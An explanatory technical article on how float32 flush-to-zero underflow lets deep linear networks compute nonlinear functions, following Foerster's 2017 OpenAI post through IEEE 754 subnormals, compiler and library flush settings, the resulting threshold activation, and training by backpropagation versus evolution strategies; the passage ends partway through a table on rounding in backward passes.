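# Evolution strategies, floating-point underflow and nonlinear computation in linear networks

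## Linear networks, float32 and what happens near zero

A linear network is a neural network that consists only of matrix multiplications and added constants. In exact arithmetic, such a network can compute only functions whose output changes at a constant rate as the input changes, however many layers it has. On 29 September 2017, Jakob Foerster of OpenAI reported in a short blog post, *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks*, that linear networks on real computers escape this limit because 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is not linear close to zero. He trained one to classify handwritten digits using evolution strategies, a method that evaluates a network only by running it, and it did better than a linear classifier does on the same task. The post includes the network's code but is not peer-reviewed, so its arithmetic is worth checking line by line. Two details are wrong, but neither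 invalidates the claim.

### Why stacked linear layers collapse

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of adjustable numbers, the weights, and adds a constant, the bias, to each entry. Most networks then apply an activation function to each entry before the next layer. This is a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line, such as tanh or the rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without activation functions, adding layers does not expand what the network can compute.

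Two small matrices are enough to see why. Let the first layer multiply by W1 and the second by W2:

```
W1 = | 1  2 |     W2 = | 1  0 |     W2 W1 = | 1  2 |
     | 0  1 |          | 3  1 |             | 3  7 |
```

The first layer maps the input (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the second maps that to (3, 10). Multiplying (1, 1) by the single matrix W2 W1 also gives (3, 10). The results match for every input because W2 (W1 x) = (W2 W1) x.

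Added constants do not change this. Suppose the first layer also adds b1 = (1, 0) and the second adds b2 = (0, −2), so that the output for (1, 1) becomes (4, 11). Multiplying out gives

W2 (W1 x + b1) + b2 = (W2 W1) x + (W2 b1 + b2),

and the last bracket is a fixed list of numbers, here (1, 1). One layer with the matrix W2 W1 and the constant (1, 1) does everything the two layers did. Mathematicians would call the result affine, because of the constant, but "linear" is the usual word in machine learning. The same step folds a third layer into the first two, and a hundredth into the first ninety-nine. Foerster's network holds 669,706 weights and biases, and on paper a single layer with 7,850 could replace it.

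No linear network of any depth can compute "exclusive or", the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A linear network computes an affine function, and any affine function f satisfies f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0). For exclusive or, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2.

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks as a simplified case of deep learning, because their layers collapse into a single linear map while their weights still change nonlinearly during training. Foerster makes a stranger claim, that the output itself is a nonlinear function of the input.

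The algebra above relies on associativity, which allows a chain of additions or multiplications to be regrouped, and distributivity, which makes (a + b) × c equal to a × c + b × c. Both rules hold for real numbers but can fail for the rounded numbers a computer uses. A program therefore has a written function, which its formula defines over exact real numbers, and an executed function, which the machine computes with rounding. The collapse theorem applies to the written function.

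### The float32 format

Foerster's network runs in float32, the 32-bit format of IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic that nearly all hardware has followed since 1985. A float32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits, and for ordinary numbers these encode

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127).

NVIDIA's *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of the company's programming guide for graphics processors (GPUs), uses −192, or −1.5 × 2^7, as its example. The sign bit is 1, the exponent field holds 7 + 127 = 134, or 10000110 in binary, and the fraction field holds 0.5, a 1 followed by 22 zeros. The leading 1 of "1.5" is not stored, because every ordinary number has it.

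Two exponent patterns are reserved. An exponent of all ones marks infinity and "not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0. An exponent of all zeros marks zero and some very small numbers described below. The smallest exponent left for ordinary numbers, which the standard calls normal, is therefore 1 − 127 = −126. The smallest positive normal number is 2^-126, or about 1.2 × 10^-38, which Foerster calls min.

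Float32 has 2^23 evenly spaced numbers, about 8.4 million, between each power of two and the next, so the spacing doubles at every power of two. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are 2^-23 apart, roughly 0.00000012. Around 192 the spacing is 2^-16. Above 16,777,216 it is 2, so float32 cannot represent 16,777,217.

Most exact results fall between two neighbouring float32 values. The usual rule, rounding to nearest, returns the closer one, or on an exact tie the one whose last fraction bit is 0. Neither 2/3 nor 0.1 terminates in binary, so float32 stores a nearby value for each. For normal numbers the relative error is at most one part in 2^24, about six parts in a hundred million.

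Even this small error breaks associativity. In an NVIDIA example, the three numbers one fraction step above 2, 1 and 8 have an exact sum of about 11.0000013. Adding the first two and then the third gives about 11.0000019, while adding the last two before the first gives about 11.0000010. Every operation in both cases follows IEEE 754. Float32 addition is therefore not strictly linear at any scale, but a discrepancy in the seventh or eighth digit looks like noise. Near zero, the discrepancy can be as large as the numbers themselves.

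### Gradual underflow and flush-to-zero

The next number above min is min + 2^-149. Below min, the exponent field can't go any lower, so the normal numbers stop and the next value down is zero, 2^-126 away. That gap is 2^23 (8,388,608) times as wide as the one just above min. Foerster gives the ratio as 2^20, about a million, which is too small by a factor of eight because the 23 fraction bits he lists give 2^23. The error doesn't affect his argument, which needs only that the ratio be enormous.

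IEEE 754 fills the gap between zero and min with subnormal numbers, which older texts call denormals. When the exponent field is all zeros, the hardware reads the number as 0.fraction × 2^-126, with a leading 0 instead of a leading 1. This gives 2^23 − 1 values in the gap, spaced 2^-149 apart, the same as the values just above min. Smaller subnormals have fewer significant bits, and the smallest, 2^-149 or about 1.4 × 10^-45, has only one.

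Underflow occurs when a nonzero result is smaller in magnitude than min, the smallest positive normal number. The default in IEEE 754, gradual underflow, rounds such a result to the nearest subnormal. Many machines also offer a flush-to-zero setting, which replaces it with zero. For example, gradual underflow keeps a result of 0.9 min to about seven significant digits, while flush-to-zero returns 0, a relative error of 100%.

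William Kahan, the Berkeley mathematician who was the chief architect of IEEE 754, argued for gradual underflow. His main argument starts from the fact that every float32 number is a whole multiple of 2^-149. With subnormals, every whole multiple of 2^-149 up to 2^-125 is also a float32 number, so any sum or difference of two float32 numbers that falls in that range is computed exactly. It follows that x − y equals zero only if x equals y. Programmers often rely on this, for instance when they check that x and y differ before computing 1/(x − y). With x = 1.5 min and y = min, the check succeeds with or without flush-to-zero. Gradual underflow then gives x − y = 2^-127 and a reciprocal of 2^127, which float32 can hold. Flush-to-zero gives x − y = 0, and the program divides by zero.

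Kahan also argues from the size of the error. Gradual underflow changes a result by at most 2^-150, the same limit as for ordinary rounding of numbers just above min, so an analysis that already allows for rounding can often account for it. Flushing can change a result by nearly 2^-126, about 16 million times as much.

Even with gradual underflow, arithmetic near zero is not fully linear. Sums no longer have underflow error, but products still round, so 0.4 × 2^-149 becomes 0. Gradual underflow lowers the scale at which linearity breaks from about 10^-38 to about 10^-45.

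Hardware makers offer flush-to-zero because subnormal numbers can be slow. Intel processors handle normal numbers directly in their circuits but usually need a software routine for subnormal ones, according to Intel's *Operating on Denormals* (2024). Intel's *Developer Guide and Reference* gives the delay as up to hundreds of clock cycles, and recommends scaling the values up, using a format with a wider range, or flushing. Researchers have used this slowdown in an attack in which a malicious web site times a browser's arithmetic to read the contents of another site's page. On GPUs, subnormal numbers can require extra instructions. NVIDIA gives the example of the reciprocal square root in a simulation of moving bodies, where the compiler by default generates additional code for subnormal inputs that never occur. Audio programmers often set subnormal signals to zero because nobody can hear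 them.

The speed argument for flushing has weakened in some cases. Matt Arsenault, a developer on the LLVM compiler project, noted in a code review that on modern AMD graphics hardware the flushing version is slower for some functions, though still faster for others (Arsenault (2024), in *[clang] Disable FTZ/DAZ when compiling shared libraries by default*).

### Where the rules of algebra fail

Foerster's first example depends on the difference between two kinds of flushing. "Flush to zero" (FTZ) replaces subnormal results with zero, while "denormals are zero" (DAZ) makes an operation treat subnormal inputs as zero.

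To show that distributivity fails, Foerster sets a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. He gets (a + b) × c = 0, because the sum is flushed to zero, but a × c + b × c = 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Since a and b are themselves subnormal, the example needs a machine that flushes subnormal results but keeps subnormal inputs. Both expressions give 0 with DAZ on, and 0.9 with gradual underflow.

Machines that treat subnormal inputs as zero are not rare. In August 2017, the month before the post, developers of the GCC compiler were discussing HSAIL, a low-level language for GPUs and similar processors, in which "ftz" sets both subnormal inputs and subnormal outputs to zero. The reply by Myers (2017), in *[PATCH] -fftz-math* consists mostly of questions about what that entails, such as whether copying a subnormal number should turn it into zero and whether a comparison should flush its inputs first.

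Foerster's numbers do result from the mixture of operations he describes for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. An ordinary TensorFlow operation adds a and b and returns zero, while a matrix-multiplication library that keeps subnormals multiplies each of them by c and returns 0.4 and 0.5. He does not explain this beside the example.

Using only normal inputs avoids this difficulty. Let a = 1.5 min, b = −min and c = 2^126. All three are normal, so a setting that flushes subnormal inputs to zero does not affect them. The sum a + b is 0.5 min, which plain flush-to-zero turns into 0, so (a + b) × c is 0. Multiplying first gives a × c + b × c = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The two sides of the distributive law therefore differ by 0.5, a number of ordinary size.

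Foerster's example of associativity failing works as it stands, because its inputs are also normal. He sets a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min and c = min. Adding a and b first gives 0.9 min, which flushes to 0, and adding c then gives min. Adding b and c first gives −0.6 min, which also flushes to 0, and adding a then gives 2.5 min. The true sum is 1.9 min.

| Calculation | Gradual underflow | Flush results only | Flush results and inputs |
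|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min, c = 1/min: (a + b) × c | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| same numbers: a × c + b × c | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| a = 1.5 min, b = −min, c = 2^126: (a + b) × c | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| same numbers: a × c + b × c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a = 2.5 min, b = −1.6 min, c = min: (a + b) + c | 1.9 min | min | min |
| same numbers: (b + c) + a | 1.9 min | 2.5 min | 2.5 min |

Every pair matches in the gradual underflow column, which illustrates Kahan's point about exact sums. The effect Foerster exploited therefore exists only where subnormals are switched off.

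### Where the setting is made

On an NVIDIA GPU, each float32 addition instruction either keeps subnormals or flushes them to zero, and the compiler chooses which when it builds the code. A program that combines separately compiled code can therefore do both. Foerster reported in 2017 that TensorFlow did. The GPU and cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library of matrix routines, kept subnormals by default, but TensorFlow's developers compiled its own operations with the option ftz=true, which flushes them. As a result, every TensorFlow operation except matrix multiplication was followed by a hidden nonlinearity for values near 10^-38.

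NVIDIA's own compiler still keeps subnormals by default (-ftz=false), while the option --use_fast_math flushes them to zero. According to an NVIDIA white paper, the fast mode also gives up exact rounding for division and square roots, and the flags affect only single precision. Atomic additions, which let many threads safely add to one memory location, are an exception. In float32 they always flush subnormals in the GPU's global memory and never in shared memory, regardless of the flag.

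Higher-level libraries differ in whether they flush subnormals to zero. According to its version 5.4 documentation, the GPU array library CuPy sets -ftz=true, and its results near zero may differ from NumPy's. PyTorch has a function, *torch.set_flush_denormal*, that turns flushing on or off on the CPU, which suggests that PyTorch keeps subnormals by default. On AMD's Instinct MI200 accelerators, flushing depends on the instruction, because certain 16-bit matrix instructions flush subnormal inputs and outputs but the matching float32 ones do not, according to PyTorch's *numerical accuracy* documentation.

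The documentation for JAX, Google's numerical library, states only that "some environments" flush. In its example, the next float32 number above zero, displayed in rounded form as 10^-45, becomes 0 when multiplied by 1. XLA, the compiler that JAX uses, has a separate option for flushing on GPUs, xla_gpu_ftz, which appears in a copy of its option list on Code Maven. An older snapshot of TensorFlow in Android's code repository contains a helper that switches on FTZ and DAZ together on the CPU, and another that switches both off.

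On Intel-style CPUs the two settings are bits in a control register, and arithmetic follows whichever values were last written there. According to Intel's *ftz, Qftz* (2026), Intel's C++ compiler sets both bits by default when it compiles the main program at any optimization level except the lowest, O0, and the settings then apply to every thread of the process. A mathematical library loaded into that process runs with the same settings, even if its developers tested it with different ones. Intel also warns that the two flags are not compatible with the IEEE standard.

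GCC is more conservative. Kunpeng's *Disabling FTZ and DAZ*, a guide to getting matching results from different compilers, reports that GCC flushes only under -ffast-math, an option that trades strict correctness for speed. Code that assumes subnormals never occur can give wrong results when they do. A 2016 bug report to the NetBSD operating-system project describes programs built with -ffast-math on a system where the flushing flags had stayed off, and the square root of 10^-39 came out as minus infinity.

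Clang, another major compiler, had a related problem with shared libraries, the files of code that several programs load as they run. The change that Arsenault was reviewing in February 2024 would stop Clang from setting the flags by default when it builds one. His main example of harm was that comparing a number with zero and directly testing whether it is zero can give different answers when they should agree, because the comparison may flush its input and the direct test does not. A numerical computing course at IN2P3, the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, warns programmers against calling an outside library while the flags are set unless that library also expects them, and says that Rust has no safe way to set them.

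Anyone who rebuilds Foerster's network has to check whether each operation flushes subnormals to zero. If every operation is compiled with NVIDIA's default options, the network keeps its subnormals, and activations around 10^-38, where the 2017 network was nonlinear, pass through almost unchanged.

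## The activation function that underflow creates

The code in OpenAI's post applies a nonlinear function that sets any value smaller than one half in magnitude to zero and leaves every other value unchanged.

### The published code

The network takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two hidden layers of 512 numbers each, and returns ten scores, one for each digit. Three weight matrices connect these layers. The code draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation is √(2/784), about 0.051, for the first matrix and √(2/512), exactly 0.0625, for the other two. All biases start at zero.

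The function that computes the scores takes the weights and biases as an argument, so a training program can call it on many altered copies of them, as evolution strategies requires. The code omits the training loop and the step that loads the images, so it does not show an important detail, whether the pixels run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

With S = 2^125, or about 4.3 × 10^37, the computation consists of three lines:

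```
h1 = (x W1 + b1) / S
h2 = h1 W2 + b2 / S
o  = (h2 W3 + b3 / S) × S
```

In exact arithmetic, S cancels because the first line divides by it, the second line keeps everything at the reduced scale, and the third line multiplies by it again. The function as written is affine, and S only affects the float32 arithmetic used to compute it.

### From the constant to a threshold

Let v be one entry of x W1 + b1, a number of ordinary size. Dividing v by S gives v × 2^-125, which is 2v × min because min is 2^-126.

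If v is at least 0.5 in magnitude, the result is a normal number. Float32 stores it exactly, because dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent. If v is smaller than 0.5, the result is subnormal, and TensorFlow's division flushes it to zero. Multiplying by S afterwards restores v in the first case and gives zero in the second. The division has therefore applied the hard threshold

T(v) = v if |v| ≥ 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

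The second layer applies T through a different operation. The matrix multiplication keeps subnormals, so it returns a weighted sum s × 2^-125 even when s is below 0.5. TensorFlow then adds the bias, and this addition flushes small results. Adding a bias of zero looks like a wasted step, but it is the step that makes the layer nonlinear. The third line works the same way. Apart from rounding, the machine executes

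```
a1 = T(x W1 + b1)
a2 = T(a1 W2 + T(b2))
o  = T(a2 W3 + T(b3))
```

The last T acts on the ten digit scores. It never reverses the order of two scores, but it can create ties by setting several small scores to zero.

The table compares T with the rectified linear unit (ReLU).

| v | v / 2^125 | T(v) | ReLU(v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 min | −2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −1 min | −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −0.8 min | 0 | 0 |
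| 0.1 | 0.2 min | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.49 | 0.98 min | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 1 min | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 4 min | 2 | 2 |

The graph of T is the line y = v, except between v = −0.5 and v = 0.5, where T is zero. T jumps by 0.5 at each end of this interval.

Dividing by 2^k puts the threshold at 2^(k − 126), so Foerster's choice of 2^125 gives a threshold of 0.5, while 2^126 would give 1 and 2^120 would give 1/64. With 2^100 the threshold would be about 0.000000015, and the network would be linear for practical purposes. Foerster's constant places the threshold close to the typical size of the values inside the network.

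### Biases smaller than one half

The code adds the first bias, b1, before it divides by S, so b1 can take any value. It divides b2 and b3 by S before adding them, and the division also flushes either one to zero if its magnitude is below 0.5 and keeps it at full size otherwise. A bias of 0.3 in the second or third layer therefore has no effect on the output.

The biases in the second and third layers all start at zero, so small changes to them during training have no effect. The loss is minor, because they make up only 522 of the network's 669,706 parameters.

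Once such a bias is active, the result depends on whether the addition flushes only its results or also treats subnormal inputs as zero. Suppose the weighted sum is 0.3 and the bias is 0.6. In the first case the addition returns 0.9. In the second, the 0.3 is set to zero before the addition, so the result is 0.6. When the bias is zero, both kinds of addition give T of the weighted sum.

### How many values the threshold removes

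The post does not report how often T returns zero, but the initial weight scales allow an estimate. The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, they have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so the mean squared pixel is 0.13² + 0.31², or about 0.112.

Each entry of x W1 is a sum of 784 pixels, each multiplied by a random weight, so the entries across the first layer roughly follow a normal distribution. The variance is 784 × (2/784) × 0.112 = 0.224, so the standard deviation is 0.47. About 71% of the entries therefore lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and T sets them to zero.

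T zeroes only the small values, which carry little of the signal, so the mean square falls only from 0.224 to about 0.173. The second layer sums 512 such values with weights of variance 2/512, which doubles the mean square to 0.346. The standard deviation is then 0.59, and T zeroes about 60% of the values. The same calculation for the ten output scores gives a standard deviation of 0.78, with 48% of values zeroed.

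These are estimates for an average image, and they depend heavily on the pixel scale. The same calculation with other common scales gives:

| Pixel scale | First layer set to zero | Second layer | Output scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 71% | 60% | 48% |
| Standardized (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 28% | 20% | 14% |
| 0 to 255 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

With raw pixels from 0 to 255, T would leave nearly every value unchanged and the untrained network would be almost linear. Foerster writes that he made sure the activations were small enough to fall in the nonlinear range, which suggests he used small inputs.

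The share of zeros falls from layer to layer because the weight scales include a factor of 2, the usual choice for ReLU networks. ReLU removes half of the mean square on average, and the factor restores it. T removes less than a quarter in the first layer, so the values grow. If their standard deviation were below about 0.33, T would remove more than half of the mean square, and the values would shrink with every layer until all were zero. A much deeper network would drift toward a linear function or toward zero unless its designer chose the weight scales for T. This is not a serious problem with only two hidden layers.

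According to *How far can we go without convolution* (2015), a large share of zeros is normal in ReLU networks but has a drawback. If a unit is off for most images, only the few images that turn it on train the weights leading into it. The same is true of T when weight changes are too small to move a value across the threshold.

### Computing "exclusive or" by hand

One threshold in one hidden layer is enough for "exclusive or", which no affine function can compute. Take two hidden units, one that receives x1 + x2 and another that receives 0.4 x1 + 0.4 x2, and combine them as

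f(x1, x2) = T(x1 + x2) − 2.5 × T(0.4 x1 + 0.4 x2).

| x1, x2 | x1 + x2 | T of it | 0.4 x1 + 0.4 x2 | T of it | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without T, the formula is (x1 + x2) − 2.5 × 0.4 × (x1 + x2), which ordinary algebra reduces to zero for every input. The written function of this network is therefore the constant 0, while the executed function is "exclusive or".

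The two units receive the same sum, s = x1 + x2, at different scales. T(s) is zero when the magnitude of s is below 0.5, and 2.5 × T(0.4 s) is zero when it is below 1.25. Above these thresholds, each term equals s. Subtracting the second term from the first therefore gives s when its magnitude is between 0.5 and 1.25, and zero otherwise. Of the sums 0, 1 and 2, only 1 lies in this band. With more than two inputs of 0 or 1, the same two units detect whether exactly one input is 1.

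The example fits the layout of Foerster's code. The first line computes the two hidden units, with weights of 1 and 0.4, and the last line combines them, with weights of 1 and −2.5. The final threshold leaves outputs of 0 and 1 unchanged.

### ReLU and hard shrinkage

ReLU and T both return zero for part of their input range and copy the rest, but they behave differently when the input changes scale. Doubling the input of ReLU doubles its output, so ReLU is equally nonlinear for inputs around 10^-6 and around 10^6. T has a fixed threshold, so it returns only zeros if every input is around 10^-6 and copies every input if they are all around 10^6. Foerster therefore had to control the size of the activations, which a ReLU network does not require.

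ReLU sets all negative values to zero and keeps small positive ones, while T sets small values of either sign to zero. ReLU has a corner at zero but no jump. T jumps at ±0.5, where a tiny change in the input can change the output by 0.5.

Engineers have long used T in signal processing, where it is called hard shrinkage or hard thresholding. A typical use is removing noise from a recording. A program converts the recording into a list of coefficients, chosen so that the signal is concentrated in a few large ones while the noise is spread over all of them. It then sets every coefficient whose magnitude is below a threshold to zero and converts the list back. PyTorch provides the function as Hardshrink, with a default threshold of 0.5. The one difference from T is that Hardshrink returns 0 for an input of exactly 0.5, where T returns 0.5.

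### What the matrix multiplication must keep

The threshold is useful only if TensorFlow's own operations flush subnormals and the matrix multiplication does not. In the second layer, the matrix multiplication takes each hidden value as T(v) × 2^-125 and multiplies it by a weight. With a typical hidden value of 0.7 and a typical weight of 0.0625, the product is about 0.044 × 2^-125, or 0.09 min, which is subnormal. The layer depends on adding up 512 of these products, which together can exceed min.

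If the matrix routine also flushed, it would lose almost all of the second layer's products. A product survives only if the hidden value times the weight is at least 0.5. For an image with an average amount of ink, a rough calculation from the initial weight scales gives a chance of about one in a hundred million, and the second layer computes only 262,144 products per image. Many processors multiply and add in a single instruction, but this would not help, because the running total starts at zero and the processor would reset it to zero after each small product.

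Before training, such a network would return ten zeros for almost every image. Small changes to the weights would leave the scores at zero, so evolution strategies would have almost nothing to compare. Foerster's network did train, which is indirect evidence that cuBLAS kept subnormals, as he reported.

TensorFlow's build rules support the other half of his account. In a later copy of TensorFlow in Android's code repository, the rules for compiling GPU operations and user-written operations both pass ftz=true to NVIDIA's compiler. These rules do not affect cuBLAS, because NVIDIA supplies it already compiled. In Clang, the equivalent option marks each function in the compiled file as flushing denormals to zero, as jlebar (2016), in *[CUDA] Add --cuda-flush-denormals-to-zero* explains.

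The same Python code would behave differently on a CPU. TensorFlow's CPU operations use Eigen, a C++ library for matrix arithmetic. According to *remove denormal flushing in fp32tobf16 for avx & avx512*, a proposed change to Eigen, TensorFlow sets the flushing mode whenever it creates a new Eigen thread, so the matrix multiplication would flush along with everything else. But the TensorFlow helper in Android's repository that turns flushing on works only on Intel-style processors with SSE3 instructions, and a comment in the code lists support for other architectures, such as ARM, as future work. On an ARM machine, the network is therefore linear unless something else turns flushing on.

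Caffe2's *init_denormals.cc*, a file from another machine-learning framework, leaves both CPU flushing flags off unless the user turns them on.

| Setting | Division and addition | Matrix multiplication | Network at its initial weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow on an NVIDIA GPU, as Foerster describes it | flush | keeps subnormals | applies T in each layer |
| TensorFlow on an Intel-style CPU | flush | flushes | returns zeros for almost every image |
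| Caffe2 on a CPU, default flags | keep subnormals | keeps subnormals | linear |

The all-zero result comes from the small weights. The last layer of the "exclusive or" network above has weights of 1 and −2.5, so its nonzero products are all normal numbers, and the network works even if the matrix multiplication flushes denormals to zero.

A small change to the code would also remove the dependence on the matrix library. If each layer divided its values by S and immediately multiplied them by S again, the division would apply T and the matrix multiplication would receive only numbers of ordinary size. However, a compiler that simplifies formulas could remove both steps, since they have no effect in exact arithmetic.

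Before running the original code, one can test how a matrix routine handles subnormal numbers. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) describes such tests for the matrix-multiplication units in newer NVIDIA GPUs. One test multiplies the smallest normal number, min, by 1/2 and sets all other inputs to zero. A nonzero result means that the unit can produce subnormal numbers from normal ones. A more direct test for Foerster's network is to add three products of min and 0.4. A routine that keeps subnormal running totals returns 1.2 min, while one that flushes them to zero at every step returns 0. A routine that flushed only the finished sum would also pass, and it would be adequate for the network because the bias addition flushes that sum anyway.

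Newer hardware seems likely to pass. *Generalized Methodology for Determining Numerical Features of Hardware Floating-Point Matrix Multipliers* (2025) notes that earlier studies agree that data-centre GPUs support subnormals in their matrix units, and sets out to check consumer models. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that in 16-bit arithmetic on these units, a product with one subnormal factor keeps only that factor's reduced precision, so the unit can lose smaller terms when it adds them. Foerster's network avoids this because the hidden values that enter each matrix multiplication are either zero or normal.

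### The same network with gradual underflow

If every operation keeps subnormals, dividing v by S rounds v × 2^-125 to the nearest multiple of 2^-149, the spacing of the subnormal numbers, instead of removing small values. Multiplying by S then gives v rounded to the nearest multiple of 2^-24, or about 0.00000006.

Between 0 and 0.5, the function now rises in 2^23 (8,388,608) steps of 2^-24 each, instead of a single jump of 0.5. The result differs from v by at most 2^-25, about 0.00000003. In the "exclusive or" network, 0.4 passes through almost unchanged, so the two terms cancel and the output is 0 for all four inputs.

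A different constant could bring back a large nonlinearity. Dividing by a further 2^24 would bring values of ordinary size down to the bottom of the subnormal range, where float32 can store only whole multiples of 2^-149. Scaling back up would then give each value rounded to the nearest whole number. The code would need two divisions, because 2^149 is too large for float32. It would also have to scale the values up before each matrix multiplication, since products with weights of 0.0625 would otherwise mostly round to zero.

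Small steps can also matter without underflow if the weights are large enough to magnify them. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (2026) proves that rounding errors alone let networks with the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged, represent all floating-point functions. At the initial weights of Foerster's network, steps of 2^-24 are far too small to change which digit scores highest unless two scores are almost exactly tied.

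## Training the network: backpropagation and evolution strategies

The weights of the "exclusive or" network were calculated by hand. A network with 669,706 parameters needs a training program, and the standard method, backpropagation, computes gradients from the network's written formula, which does not include T.

### The slope that automatic differentiation assigns to T

Training changes a network's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of training examples, moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

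Automatic differentiation computes the gradient using derivative rules that the software library stores for each operation in the program. It combines them with the chain rule, which multiplies the slopes of successive steps. Backpropagation applies the rules from the output back to the input, so one backward pass gives the slope for every parameter.

In Foerster's code, the derivative of dividing by S is 1/S and the derivative of multiplying by S is S. Their product is 1, so automatic differentiation assigns T a slope of 1 for every input, whether or not the division underflowed. The real slope of T is 0 for inputs smaller than 0.5 in magnitude and 1 for larger ones, and T has no slope at ±0.5, where it jumps.

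For the "exclusive or" network, f = T(x1 + x2) − 2.5 × T(0.4 x1 + 0.4 x2), automatic differentiation uses the chain rule and gives a slope of 1 − 2.5 × 0.4 = 0 with respect to each input. This would mean that the output does not depend on the inputs, but the network returns 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 1).

*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) defines the computed gradient as a specific sequence of rounded multiplications. The program starts with the slope of the loss at the output, multiplies it by the last weight matrix, then by the slope of the last activation function, and so on back to the first matrix. In any linear network every activation slope is 1, so only the weight matrices remain. The input image does not appear in the product, so for a given slope at the output, the computed gradient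 with respect to the image is the same for all images.

Park and colleagues also note that a program can apply two matrices A and B one after the other or multiply by their product AB. The two versions are mathematically the same function, but their computed gradients can differ because the rounding differs.

### Backpropagation through the real forward pass

Backpropagation starts with a forward pass that runs on the machine and therefore includes T. The program compares the executed outputs with the correct digits and uses the executed activations, including the zeros, to compute the slopes for the weights, so the only error is in the slope of T. The OpenAI post calls differentiation libraries "blind" to the nonlinearity near zero and says that training a network to exploit it by backpropagation would be "difficult or impossible", but "impossible" is too strong.

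Engineers use the same combination on purpose in the straight-through estimator, which runs a step-like function forward and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. It is a standard way to train quantized networks, whose weights or activations can take only a few values. Some of these networks train even though they keep only the sign of each activation, a function further from the identity than T is.

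A slope of 1 is also a reasonable average for T, which rises from −2 to 2 as its input goes from −2 to 2. The average slope is lower in the untrained first layer, where the inputs cluster around zero. With pixels from 0 to 1, raising every input to T in that layer by 0.01 would raise the outputs by about 0.0077 on average. The 29% of units already outside the threshold contribute 0.0029 of this. The 1% that cross the threshold contribute the other 0.0048, because each of their outputs changes by 0.5. Backpropagation with a slope of 1 therefore overstates the layer's average response by about 30%. The textbook derivative of T, which is 0 inside the threshold and 1 outside, understates it by about 60% because it leaves out the jumps.

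The problem arises in individual units. Suppose a unit returns T(w), the desired output is 0.2 and the loss is the squared error. At w = 0.3 the output is 0 and the computed slope of the loss is −0.4, so the program raises w. The output stays at 0 until w reaches 0.5, then jumps to 0.5. The computed slope is now 0.6, so the program lowers w. The weight hovers around 0.5 and the output alternates between 0 and 0.5, although an output of 0 has the lower loss. In a layer of 512 units, others can compensate, so training would probably be noisy but not fail outright.

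The biases in the second and third layers would also behave strangely, because backpropagation gives them a nonzero slope even while T sets them to zero. The program would keep changing them without affecting the output until one reached 0.5 and suddenly shifted a unit by that amount.

The backward pass would also run close to the largest number float32 can hold, which is not a concern for ordinary quantized networks. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct digit, the slope with respect to each score lies between −1 and 1. The backward pass multiplies this slope by S = 2^125, and the intermediate slopes of the second and third layers stay at that scale until they are multiplied by an activation of around 2^-125 or divided by S. The largest float32 number is just below 2^128, which leaves a margin of about a factor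 of eight.

That is enough if the program averages the loss over the batch. If it sums the losses instead, the slope for a bias in the last layer adds up over all the images before the division by S, and a total of 8 or more overflows to infinity. The fix is easy, but a programmer who did not know about the overflow might well conclude that backpropagation fails.

The post does not test this. Its backpropagation baseline did about as well as a linear classifier, but the post mentions keeping activations small only for the network trained with evolution strategies (ES). The baseline may have run at an ordinary scale, where the network really is linear. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which Foerster co-wrote, still cites the 2017 network as an example of an architecture unsuitable for backpropagation. On the reasoning above, backpropagation would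 learn something from T, with a biased gradient. A small experiment could measure how much.

### Rounding in ordinary backward passes

Float32 can change computed gradients even in networks with standard activation functions and values of normal size. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, where any slope between 0 and 1 is mathematically defensible. TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX all use 0. In exact arithmetic the choice should not matter, because with probability 1 no unit's input is exactly zero during training.

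Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU’(0) on backpropagation*, trained two copies of a network on MNIST with the same starting weights and batches. One copy set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, and the other set it to 1. Their weights were identical for the first 64 steps. At step 65 the sum of the absolute differences between the weights jumped above 1, because the input to one ReLU unit was computed as exactly zero. The two copies did not diverge in 64-bit arithmetic.

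They then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units and looked for batches on which the two choices gave different gradients.

| Precision | Weight sets with at least one affected batch | Share of all batches affected | Median difference, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% | 117 times |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 times |
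| 64 bits | 0% | 0% | 0 |

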